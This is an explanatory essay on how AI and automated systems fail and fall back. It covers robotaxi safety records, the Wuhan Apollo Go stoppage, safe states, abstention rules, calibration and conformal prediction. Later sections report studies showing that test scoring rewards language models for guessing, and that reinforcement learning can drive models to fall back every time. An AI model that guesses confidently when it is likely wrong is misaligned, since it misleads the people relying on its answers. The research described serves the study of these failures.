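The fleets have grown since 2016. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Its cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. At those rates, Waymo's cars would have had about 182 such crashes over the whole distance, and human drivers about 1,023. The difference matches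 the 841 crashes Waymo claims to have avoided.

The numbers are too large for luck to explain the gap. The evidence on serious injuries is also fairly strong. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, a 95 per cent reduction, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Even allowing for chance, the upper bound on the expected number is only about 8.

Waymo, however, doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum of 275 million. Waymo's record does include a death if every crash is counted regardless of fault. *Data*, a news report on Waymo's service in Phoenix,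 describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car struck him.

Waymo may not need 11 billion miles to show an improvement, because that figure assumes its cars cause only 20 per cent fewer deaths per mile than the benchmark. If the true reduction were 80 per cent, an exact calculation gives a four-in-five chance of showing an improvement after about 580 million miles. At its current pace, Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027.

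All of this depends on a fair comparison with human drivers. Waymo compiles its own figures, and Clubic reports that the company raises the human injury rate by 32 per cent to allow for crashes that drivers never report. Without that correction, the human rate would still be roughly four times Waymo's. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) relays another criticism, that the average human-driven fleet includes old cars without modern automatic braking, so braking technology may explain part of the difference. Waymo's injury rate may also be lower because some of its cars are empty and have no occupants to injure. In California, nearly half of Waymo's miles carry no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

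An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, also found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile over 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Clubic reports. In Austin, however, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers. There is good evidence that the cars injure fewer people, but only on the streets where they have driven.

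### When the system or its surroundings change

The rule of three assumes that p stays the same, which it usually doesn't for AI systems in use. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an email to a list of safety engineers, calls Kalra and Paddock's paper dated and points out that every software update, perhaps weekly, could invalidate earlier experience. Every change in the surroundings could do the same. Ladkin (2025), replying on the same list, sees nothing dated in the calculations. The two positions are compatible, since Koopman's points make it harder to show that a target is met than the calculations suggest.

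Suppose the water company retrains its chlorine controller every month. Each version runs for about 730 hours, so a month without failures can show only that the failure rate is below one in 243 hours. Engineers could also use the record of earlier versions as evidence, since the new one probably behaves much like them, but they would need to know how alike the versions are. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity even for conventional software. The problem is worse for a learned model, because retraining can change its behaviour on inputs unrelated to the reason for retraining. A company that rents its model over the internet may not know when the supplier has changed it.

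Distribution shift invalidates the inference even if the model never changes. Suppose the controller never fails in ordinary weather but fails once in every 100 hours of flood, and floods make up 1 per cent of its hours. Its overall rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or one failure in 10,000 hours, which is 100 times the permitted rate. No amount of failure-free running in ordinary weather would reveal this. The engineers would also have to know how often floods will come before they could use the overall rate.

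In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) argue that traditional safety assessment, which works from designs and code, is poorly suited to components that learn their behaviour from data. They propose updating the risk estimate while the system runs, based on how far its inputs have moved from the training data. So far they have demonstrated this only on a simulated convoy of vehicles.

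### How consistently AI agents perform

AI agents are much further from these targets, and the usual way of testing them misses part of the problem because benchmarks typically report the share of tasks an agent completes in one attempt. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and ran every task five times. They used 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail a fifth of the time.

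Their 12 metrics cover four properties:

- *Consistency* is whether the agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- *Robustness* is how much of its accuracy survives rewording, tool faults and changes of format.
- *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches its success.
- *Safety* is how often it breaks rules, such as refunding the wrong amount, and how much harm results.

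The metric for consistent outcomes measures repeatability, which differs from accuracy. An agent that succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task scores (2p − 1)² for that task. An agent that succeeds on all five of five attempts scores 1, and so does one that fails all five, because both results are perfectly repeatable. An agent that succeeds on three of five scores 0.04.

Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when Rabanser and colleagues rephrased the request. Newer models' stated confidence matched their accuracy better on average, but on GAIA it was no better at separating right answers from wrong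 ones. Newer models also broke fewer rules. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

These results come from two benchmarks, and a different program for running the agents might change them. A language model judged the rule-breaking, and it can make mistakes. The small number of tasks is an even bigger problem for anyone with a strict target. If an agent passed all 130 trials (five runs of 26 tasks) and the trials were independent, the rule of three would still only put its failure rate below 2.3 per cent.

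An agent can seem much more reliable on one measure than on another that looks similar. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time on every task has a pass@5 of 99.999 per cent and a pass^5 of 59 per cent. Pass@k suits a shopping assistant, because the shopper can try again until it finds the right charger. Pass^k is closer to what a benefit agency needs, because the decision on a claim shouldn't depend on which run of the software handled the form.

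Consistency is harder to achieve on longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, expresses ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. An 80 per cent horizon uses the same scale but requires success four times out of five, so it is shorter. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours and the same small chance of ruining the task in each minute of work. Its 80 per cent horizon would be about 5 hours, its 99 per cent horizon 14 minutes and its 99.9 per cent horizon 83 seconds. Real agents needn't follow this pattern, since they sometimes notice and repair their mistakes. But a long 50 per cent horizon is weak evidence that an agent can be left in charge of a water works.

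### What a safety case adds

When no single test can show that a system meets its target, engineers can combine several kinds of evidence in a *safety case*. This is a written argument, with evidence for each step, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's Ministry of Defence, for example, has asked contractors to make such cases for the reliability of their software instead of prescribing how to develop it.

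For the chlorine controller, the case might start with the claim that no wrong dose lasts long enough to harm anyone. It would support that claim with the simulated running, the records from the works, a calculation of how quickly water mixes in the storage tank, and a plan for floods. This has an advantage over a bare failure rate because a reviewer can see, for instance, that the argument assumes a working chlorine probe, and ask what happens when slime coats it.

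A safety case can still look stronger than it is. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993 that engineers usually combined different kinds of evidence informally, and often unconvincingly. Three weak arguments might support each other, or they might all depend on the same simulator. The developer usually writes the case and has an interest in its conclusion. Koopman describes a similar incentive for driverless-car companies to pick the human benchmark that makes their cars look best.

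Engineers disagree about the remedy. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue for stating confidence in each claim as a probability, which would expose weak support before the system is deployed. They report that some practitioners they respect oppose putting numbers on design faults, because numbers make it easy for people to deceive themselves. Both positions have merit, but without numbers it is hard to tell whether a one-in-a-million target is achievable or a thousand times too ambitious.

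A better option is often to require less reliability from the AI. *Design for Validation*, a paper on flight-critical computers, recommends designing a system so that its reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities that nobody can determine accurately. Suppose a simple device at the water works blocks dangerous doses and fails only once in 1,000 times. If its failures are independent of the controller's, the controller can make one dangerous error per 1,000 hours and the works will still meet its limit of one per million hours. Engineers could demonstrate that the controller meets this lower target by running it for 3,000 hours, or 125 days, without a dangerous error, as long as the test included the conditions that matter and nobody retrained the model during it. They could test the blocking device separately by sending it 3,000 dangerous commands and checking that it stops every one.

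## What counts as a safe state

Engineers who block a pump from delivering a dangerous dose of chlorine must also decide what it should do instead. They look for a safe state, a condition in which the system can remain without unacceptable risk to anyone. A condition can be safe for two minutes but not for two hours, or for a passenger but not for the driver behind.

### Fail-safe, fail-silent and fail-operational designs

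On many railways, a current runs through the rails of each section of track and holds a relay closed. The signal can show green only while the relay is closed. The wheels of a train divert the current, so the relay opens and the signal turns red. A broken wire or a power cut has the same effect. With this *fail-safe* design, engineers don't have to predict every fault, because most of the faults they overlook will also stop the trains. A stationary train is safe because the same mechanism turns the signal behind it red.

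A *fail-silent* system gives no output rather than a wrong one, as when a chatbot shows an error message instead of an answer. Despite the name, this is almost the opposite of a silent failure. A fail-silent design works well when someone or something else can take over, as when a shopper goes back to the search box. The hard part is detecting errors, because a program can easily report a lost connection to a model but can't withhold a fluent, false answer unless something has identified it as false.

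*Fail-operational* systems keep performing their essential function after a fault because stopping would be dangerous. Air traffic managers can hold departing aircraft on the ground, as in the US ground stop of November 2026, but a twin-engine aircraft over an ocean has to keep flying to an airport even if one engine fails. A ventilator has to keep moving air into a patient who can't breathe unaided, at least until staff connect another machine or squeeze a bag by hand. The function has to last only until the system reaches a safe state, so an aircraft three hours from a runway needs a much larger reserve than one circling above it.

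One machine can combine all three designs. If a driverless car's planning computer is fail-silent, a backup computer can detect the missing output and take over. The brakes are fail-operational because the car needs them to stop. The car as a whole is fail-safe only if it has somewhere safe to stop.

### Two robotaxi failures

In October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, as Gioino (2026) recalls in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*. The car was pulling over after a collision. Clearing the road is sensible after most crashes, but this time the car should have stayed where it was, and moving did further harm.

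By contrast, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in traffic in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. The traffic police began receiving reports of immobilised cars at about 8:57 p.m., according to *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026). Videos showed cars with their hazard lights flashing on major roads and elevated highways while other drivers steered around them. In a video cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a police officer said that at least 100 cars had stopped.

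Lu Guanggu, a passenger, told Wang (2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*) that his car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. The app still showed the trip as active, and nobody answered his calls to customer service. After about 30 minutes, an automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of the traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded, and a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Another passenger reached an agent within seconds of pressing the emergency button and walked away.

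The police reported no injuries. Accounts of collisions conflict. Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026), an agency report, reports no accidents, while CarExpert's *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* relays a claim of at least three. Wang mentions videos of rear-ended cars, so some collisions probably happened.

Officials have said little about the cause. Early on 1 April, the police gave "system failure" as their preliminary finding. The next day, the city's transport bureau said it was investigating and would publish the results. In early September, Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

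Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than suffered a fault in their driving software. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese press account, gives the same cause and adds that the lost connection triggered a "minimum-risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. This would explain why so many cars stopped at once, but the article names no source. If the account is right, the cars were still able to drive, and the safety measure caused most of the disruption.

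Apollo Go suspended its service across Wuhan on 1 April. Three government bodies, including the industry ministry, then demanded a full safety review from cities with robotaxis. According to Infobae, regulators also stopped issuing permits, which prevented companies from adding driverless cars, starting trials or expanding to new cities. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the review ended in late June and that some cities began issuing permits again in July (*China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze*, The Straits Times, 2026).

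In August, China released a mandatory safety standard for cars that drive themselves under some or all of the conditions within a set area. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. The cars must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver, and the standard specifies when and how they carry out a minimum-risk strategy. According to 凤凰网, a late draft also required a car's onboard system to control it sensibly when communications are unstable or remote help fails. Such a rule is directly relevant to Wuhan if a lost connection was the cause there.

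### Minimal risk conditions

In driving automation, a *minimal risk condition* is a stable, stopped condition that a vehicle reaches when it can't or shouldn't finish its trip. "Minimal" means the least risk among the options still available, which can still be high. Whether stopping is a good option depends on the place, the traffic and how many other vehicles stop at the same time.

A car can safely stay in a parking bay, but on an elevated road with no hard shoulder it blocks a lane, and its passengers can't safely get out. Zhu thinks the Wuhan cars should ideally have pulled over instead of stopping in active lanes. But pulling over means crossing other people's paths, possibly with a damaged sensor, and the Cruise car shows the danger when a vehicle moves without properly accounting for what it has hit. So a car can't follow one rule for every fault. It needs to establish what has happened,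 what still works and where it is, even though the fault may have made that information unreliable.

Traffic also affects the choice. On a quiet street where cars travel at 20 miles an hour, the next driver has plenty of time to brake for a stopped car. On a fast road after dark, the driver may have very little time and has to notice the car first. Railways avoid this problem by protecting a stationary train with a red signal, but roads have no equivalent.

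The number of vehicles that stop at once matters because a company has a limited number of people who can clear them. Suppose a stopped car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hit in each minute that it blocks a lane, and the company has ten crews that each take ten minutes to clear a car. If 100 cars stop on 100 different days, each waits ten minutes, for a total of 1,000 minutes and about one expected collision. If all 100 stop together, the crews clear ten cars every ten minutes, so the average wait is 55 minutes. The total is then 5,500 minutes, with about 5.5 expected collisions.

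These rates are invented, and the calculation favors the company because it ignores the traffic jam, which would slow the crews. A jam can also delay emergency vehicles, as Waymo's stalled cars did during San Francisco's blackout in December 2025. A developer who assesses one car at a time would miss these effects and might conclude that stopping is perfectly safe.

According to FintecDaily, Apollo Go's terms in August listed network failures, lost communications and power failures among the known risks that customers accept when they book. Drivers behind the company's cars have not agreed to those risks.

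### Graded modes

Many faults don't require a stop. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists milder responses for robots, such as moving more slowly, working in a smaller area or disabling a skill that relies on a faulty sensor. A robotaxi could have four modes:

- **Full function.** The car drives anywhere it has permission to drive, as long as its sensors, brakes and communications all work.
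- **Reduced speed or scope.** The car slows down when rain shortens the distance it can see. If it loses contact with the control centre, it finishes the trip on roads it can handle alone and takes no more bookings.
- **Hold.** The car waits at the roadside, with its systems running, for a problem that should pass within minutes.
- **Stop.** The car shuts down its driving system after a serious fault or a collision, and stays put until a person has inspected it.

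Engineers have to turn each of these conditions into something the car can measure, such as the age of its latest sensor reading or the disagreement between two sensors. The survey recommends setting explicit time limits on data and commands and restricting the machine's operation when they expire. It also warns against continuing a dangerous task unchanged just because the diagnosis is uncertain. For example, a car can slow down even if it cannot determine whether its camera is dirty or broken.

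Slowing down helps because it gives a machine more time to complete its response before the danger becomes unrecoverable. A car travelling at 15 metres a second towards a stationary lorry 45 metres ahead needs v²/2a = 225/10 = 22.5 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. That leaves 22.5 metres, or 1.5 seconds, in which to detect the lorry and apply the brakes. At 10 metres a second, the car needs only 10 metres to stop, which leaves 35 metres, or 3.5 seconds, more than twice as long.

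The survey recommends that a machine also keep enough power in reserve for sensing, control, communication and braking during a fallback. A robotaxi that accepts a trip with just enough battery to finish it may have no power left to reach a lay-by.

### Ordered fallbacks and how often they occur

When a robot has no acceptable action left, its designers can specify what to try next, and in what order. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, describe a system in which a learned model ranks possible actions by their predicted progress and risk. A separate, fixed check rejects any action that breaks the robot's physical limits, however good its ranking. If the check rejects every action, the robot works through four steps until one succeeds:

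1. It stops, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance.
2. It reverses briefly to the last position from which it had an acceptable action.
3. It generates a larger set of possible actions over a shorter period and checks them again.
4. It asks a person to take over by remote control and records what it observed.

Stopping first reverses the order of graded modes, which begin with small restrictions and end with a stop. It makes sense for a robot that can stand still, because the stop gives it time to try the other steps. It would be wrong for a robot that first has to steady itself or put down a load.

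The promise that a stop is always available also has limits. Zhong and colleagues assume that the check uses a cautious model of the robot and reliable information about the space around it. They exclude sensor blind spots and loads missing from the model. A pedestrian caught under a car could well be in a blind spot or act as a load the model omits. Even perfect verification of a braking manoeuvre doesn't cover the traffic behind.

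So far, the evidence for the whole system comes from simulation. Across 600 attempts, its success rate was 7 percentage points higher than that of a version with only the fixed check. The share of collisions that its predictor missed fell from 21 to 14 per cent. These results are encouraging for the predictor, though one missed collision in seven is a lot. They don't show whether the four steps are in the best order.

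Zhong and colleagues want developers to report how often each fallback occurs alongside the collision rate, because a robot that stops constantly may never hit anything but isn't much use. In the survey, a task is a *safe success* only if the robot completes it without an unacceptable violation. A *safe failure*, in which the robot doesn't finish but harms nobody, can be either a justified intervention or an unnecessary interruption.

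Frequent stops can be a safety problem too. One robotaxi fleet might report 1 crash and 100 emergency stops per million miles, while another reports 0.8 crashes and 10,000 stops. If one stop in 10,000 causes a crash among the drivers queuing behind, and neither company counts those crashes, the true rates are 1.01 crashes per million miles for the first fleet and 1.8 for the second. A regulator who saw only the reported rates would wrongly conclude that the second fleet was 20 per cent safer.

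### Evidence for returning to normal

A fault that has gone away may come back. The survey therefore separates recovery, which restores the conditions a task depends on, from permission to resume, which it treats as part of how an organisation governs the machine in use. For a two-minute network outage, the organisation can give that permission in advance and let the system restart automatically. It should set stricter conditions for resuming than for continuing to operate. Otherwise, a car with a weak signal could switch between driving and stopping every few seconds.

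After a serious failure, the people in charge need to know at least enough about the cause to reproduce the failure and show that the system now responds well. The survey recommends deliberately introducing faults, including network loss, and checking whether the system detects them, contains them and then falls back properly. If a lost connection stopped the Wuhan cars, engineers could disconnect a group of them on a closed road and see whether they all reach the roadside.

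Baidu's return to Wuhan has been gradual. Residents posted videos of its cars from early July, some with safety drivers inside. In August, passengers could complete trips in one outlying district, while customers in another could place orders but no cars were available. In November, local officials said Apollo Go was testing on roads in the city's economic development zone to prepare for a phased return to commercial service, according to *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

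Starting small limits the harm if the cars stop again, but a quiet period is weak evidence that they won't. Apollo Go began its driverless commercial service in Wuhan in August 2022, about 43 months before the stoppage. If stoppages on that scale happen at random, once every 43 months on average, the chance of any four months passing without one is e^(−4/43), or about 91 per cent, even if Baidu has fixed nothing. Without a published cause and a test that reproduces it, outsiders can't tell whether the fault has been fixed.

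### Safe states for the shopping assistant and the chlorine controller

The safe state for the shopping assistant is to be switched off, with the basket unchanged and the ordinary search box showing. The shopper loses almost nothing, whereas pausing a decision on benefits can leave a claimant without money. If the assistant answers allergy questions only by showing the manufacturer's label, it is in a reduced mode.

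The purchase itself is the one moment when stopping can cause a problem. If the assistant fails after the shop has charged the customer's card but before the shop has recorded the order, an error message could lead the customer to pay twice. The shop should let the assistant stop freely until payment. After that, ordinary software should either complete the order or reverse the charge, and tell the customer which.

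A safe state is harder to define for the chlorine controller. Stopping the pump leaves the water untreated, and holding it at its last speed gives the right dose only while the flow stays the same. Suppose the works treats 100 litres a second with 1.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre, of which impurities use up 0.9, leaving 0.6 in the water. If the flow rises to 150 litres a second and the pump doesn't speed up, the dose falls by a third, to 1.0 milligram per litre, and the chlorine left to protect the water falls by five-sixths, to 0.1. The works should therefore keep the dose per litre constant by adjusting the pump speed to the flow.

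It also matters which dose the works holds. If slime on the probe has already made the controller raise the dose several times, the latest value should not be kept. The works should return to the last dose it used while two independent probes agreed. The table shows a possible set of modes, with limits that engineers would have to derive from their own river and equipment.

| Mode | What the works does | When it enters this mode | What it needs before returning to full function |
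|---|---|---|---|
| Full function | The AI sets the dose. | The probes agree, their readings are fresh and the river is within the tested range. | Not applicable |
| Reduced scope | The AI can move the dose by at most 10 per cent from a standard value. | The river approaches the edge of the tested range, or one probe begins to drift. | A day of normal readings, and a hand-taken sample that matches the probes |
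| Hold | The pump keeps the last trusted dose per litre for up to an hour. | The AI's output is late, or the probes disagree. | Fresh output, and 15 minutes of readings that match a hand-taken sample |
| Stop | The works shuts off the water and the chlorine together, and the town draws on stored water. | The hold runs out, the dosing pump fails, or the river changes quickly during a hold. | A known cause, a successful test with the water diverted to waste, and approval from the operator on duty |

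The works doesn't have to pass through the modes in order. In a flood, the last trusted dose may be far too low for the incoming water, so the works should stop rather than hold that dose.

Stopping the plant is safe only while the stored water lasts. If the tank holds eight hours' supply, the town is safe for about eight hours, or less if the fire service needs a lot of water. The company has to keep the tank full enough to allow a stop, much as a robotaxi has to keep some charge in its battery. Once the tank is empty, hospitals have no water, and the loss of pressure can let contaminated groundwater into the pipes. If the fault remains as the tank runs low, the least dangerous choice may be to restart with the dose set by hand and tell residents to boil their water.

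## Detecting likely errors and declining to act

The modes in the chlorine controller's table help only if the works switches to them in time. A silent failure gives no sign that the works should switch, so it needs an estimate of how likely each output is to be wrong. When the risk is too high, the system can abstain, meaning it declines to answer or act and leaves the case to a fallback.

### When abstaining is worth its cost

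Suppose a correct action costs nothing, a wrong one costs E and the fallback costs F. If an action has a probability p of being correct, it costs (1 − p) × E on average. The system should act only if this is less than the cost of the fallback:

(1 − p) × E < F, or p > 1 − F/E

Chow published this rule in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets the cost of an error at 1. In its example, the fallback costs 0.2, so the threshold is 0.8. The table applies the rule to three decisions, using invented costs.

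| Decision | Cost of the fallback | Cost of an error | Confidence needed to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which charger fits a phone | 1 (the customer uses the search box) | 5 | 0.8 |
| Whether a cake is nut-free | 1 (the assistant shows the manufacturer's label) | 1,000 | 0.999 |
| How much chlorine to add | 100 (the works shuts off the water) | 1,000 | 0.9 |

An error causes the same loss in the cake and chlorine examples, but the confidence threshold for acting differs. At 95 per cent confidence, the expected loss from acting is 50 in both cases. That is half the loss from shutting off the water, so the waterworks should act, but it is 50 times the loss from showing a label, so showing the label is better. A fallback with a larger loss justifies acting with less certainty. It also gives the water company a reason to look for one with a smaller loss. If holding the last trusted dose causes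 a loss of only 10, the threshold rises to 99 per cent.

The cost of the fallback can also vary from case to case, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows in its version of the rule. For example, shutting off the water is worse when the storage tank is nearly empty. If the shutoff costs 400 in that case, the threshold falls to 0.6.

The benefit system needs two thresholds because its two kinds of error have different costs. Suppose a wrong refusal costs 1,000, a wrong payment costs 100 and a caseworker's review costs 20. The system should pay without review if the claimant is more than 80 per cent likely to be entitled, and refuse without review only if that probability is below 2 per cent. A caseworker should review the claims in between.

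These approaches depend on a fallback that works. In its guidance for designers of AI products, Microsoft warns that a fallback may come too late to help, and that frequent fallbacks disrupt use of the system if people notice them. A late fallback can leave people with both the harm from the error and the disruption from the fallback.

The rule also needs a value for p. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only for someone who knows the exact probabilities, which is impossible in practice. Engineers have to estimate them, and can do so in several ways.

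### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence should be correct. To check this, engineers group a model's answers by confidence and count the correct ones in each group. If the numbers don't match, they can replace the stated confidence with the observed share. Stricter thresholds require more answers to check. By the rule of three, engineers need about 3,000 answers above the 0.999 threshold, all of them correct, to confirm that such answers are right at least 99.9 per cent of the time.

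Calibration guarantees only that confidence matches accuracy on average, across the kinds of cases that the engineers checked. Suppose the shopping assistant gives 10,000 answers with 90 per cent confidence and 9,000 are right. Those could include 8,550 right answers to 9,000 questions about familiar products, but only 450 to 1,000 questions about new ones. The assistant is calibrated overall, and it answers every question because its confidence exceeds the 80 per cent threshold, yet more than half of its answers about new products are wrong. If the shop's range changes so that half the questions concern new products, the assistant's accuracy falls to 70 per cent while its stated confidence stays at 90 per cent.

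A calibrated model's confidence scores can also be useless for deciding when to abstain. An assistant that is right 70 per cent of the time and reports 70 per cent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. The newer agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested on GAIA had a milder form of this problem.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

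A model can be highly confident about an input unlike anything in its training data, so some systems check the input as well as the output. Arshadizadeh and colleagues attach a monitor called SafeML to a model that reads traffic signs. SafeML compares the colours in the incoming image with those in the training images using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the smallest average shift that would turn one set of values into the other. It then resamples the data to estimate how often a familiar image would produce a distance at least that large. If the estimate is 1 per cent or less for the red, green or blue values, the vehicle stops relying on the sign reader and switches to a simpler cruise-control mode.

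A test of this kind limits only false alarms. With a 1 per cent cut-off for each colour, it should flag at most about 3 per cent of familiar images. Even a 1 per cent rate would be a nuisance at the water works, where a controller that makes a decision every minute would have about 14 false alarms a day. If the familiar inputs change, with the seasons for example, the limit on false alarms does not hold until engineers update the reference data.

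The test does not guarantee how many unfamiliar inputs it will catch, because that depends on what it measures. Suppose the monitor at the water works compares the river's flow and cloudiness with the training records. It would probably detect a flood, but it would miss a rise in dissolved organic matter that used up chlorine and left the water clear. A familiar input can also lead to a wrong output, so the absence of an alarm is not evidence that the dose is right.

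### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range or a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often it will contain the right one. Engineers at the water works could apply it as follows:

1. They take 99 past decisions that they didn't use for training, and for which they have since worked out the correct dose.
2. They calculate the size of the model's error in each case and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
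3. They take the 95th smallest error, say 0.2 milligrams per litre.
4. For each new decision, they use a range that extends 0.2 on either side of the model's dose.

If the new case is interchangeable with the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size. So there is at least a 95 per cent chance that its error is among the smallest 95, in which case the range contains the correct dose. The controller can abstain whenever the range includes a dose that, if correct, would make the chosen dose harmful.

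This works for any model, however bad, because a bad model gets a wide range. But a useful guarantee of 99.9 per cent requires at least 999 past cases.

But the guarantee covers all cases as a group, not specifically the ones on which the system acts. Suppose the benefit system processes 1,000 claims at a 95 per cent guarantee. For 800 it returns one answer, "entitled" or "not entitled". For the other 200 it returns both and sends them to a caseworker. A set with both answers always contains the right one, so all 50 permitted misses can fall among the 800. The system would then be wrong on 6.25 per cent of the claims it decided itself, and the guarantee would still hold.

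The guarantee holds only when new cases are interchangeable with the old ones. A flood violates this condition, but so do hourly river readings in ordinary weather, because each reading resembles the one before. If the model makes a large error at noon, it will probably make another at one o'clock.

### Why training can encourage guessing

Training can also reward language models for answering when they are probably wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace this problem to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. It can learn spelling, which follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to invent at least 20 per cent of the birthdays it gives.

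Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or admitting ignorance. Even a random birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Because the fallback scores the same as an error, the threshold in the abstention rule is 0, and a model should always guess on these tests. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew the date. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

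OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 52 per cent. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors. The newer model was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered, so it fell far short of a threshold of 0.8.

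OpenAI wants the main benchmarks to penalise errors more than abstentions, because a few special tests of honesty would have little effect while hundreds of others reward guessing. For example, if a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses four, answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 80 per cent likely to be right. The argument about incentives is convincing, but the SimpleQA comparison is weak evidence for it because the two models differ in many ways besides how OpenAI rewarded abstention.

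### Rewarding a model for falling back

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea more directly by changing the reward. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. A success earns 1, an error earns 0 and a fallback earns c, a number between them. An attempt that succeeds with probability p earns p on average, so, as in Chow's rule, it is worth making only if p is greater than c. A c of 0.8 suits the phone charger, while the nut-free cake would need 0.999.

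Policy gradient, the ordinary training method, often fails with this reward. Suppose an inexperienced model solves 20 per cent of its mazes and c, the reward for falling back, is 0.4. Trying a maze earns only 0.2 on average, so training makes the model fall back more often. That is the right choice at its current level of skill, but the model can't get better at mazes if it never tries them.

It is also hard to reverse. Arora and colleagues prove that as one outcome becomes nearly certain, the gradient, which determines how far each update can move the model, shrinks in proportion to the probability left for the others. The upper limit on the gradient at 99 per cent fallback is a fiftieth of the limit at 50 per cent. Their method, GracefulRL, replaces the average reward with

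(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log(1 − P(error))

Because the new objective uses a logarithm, the gain from a higher chance of success depends on the ratio of the new chance to the old. With c at 0.4, raising the chance of success from 1 to 2 per cent at the expense of fallbacks adds only 0.006 to the average reward but about 0.42 to the new objective. Going from 10 to 20 per cent also adds about 0.42 to the new objective. A model that almost always falls back therefore still has a strong incentive to succeed more often.

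The new objective no longer matches the abstention rule exactly. For example, if c is 0.8 and the model would solve a problem half the time, it should never attempt that problem under the original reward, but the new objective is highest when it attempts it 40 per cent of the time. The model makes some extra errors as a result, but it continues to practise.

### Results on mazes, mathematics and Minesweeper

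In the maze experiment, a small neural network could try to reach a goal within 50 steps or fall back by taking a clear path to a safe square. Hitting a wall or running out of time counted as an error. With c at 0.4, two standard versions of policy gradient fell back every time after a few updates. One of them, RLOO, almost stopped falling back when c was 0.1, still reached the goal sometimes at 0.2, and fell back every time at all tested values from 0.3 upwards. GracefulRL learned a useful mix of trying and falling back over a much wider range of c. But at 0.8 it also fell back every time when it had only 16 or 32 attempts per maze to learn from, and it needed 64 to keep reaching the goal sometimes.

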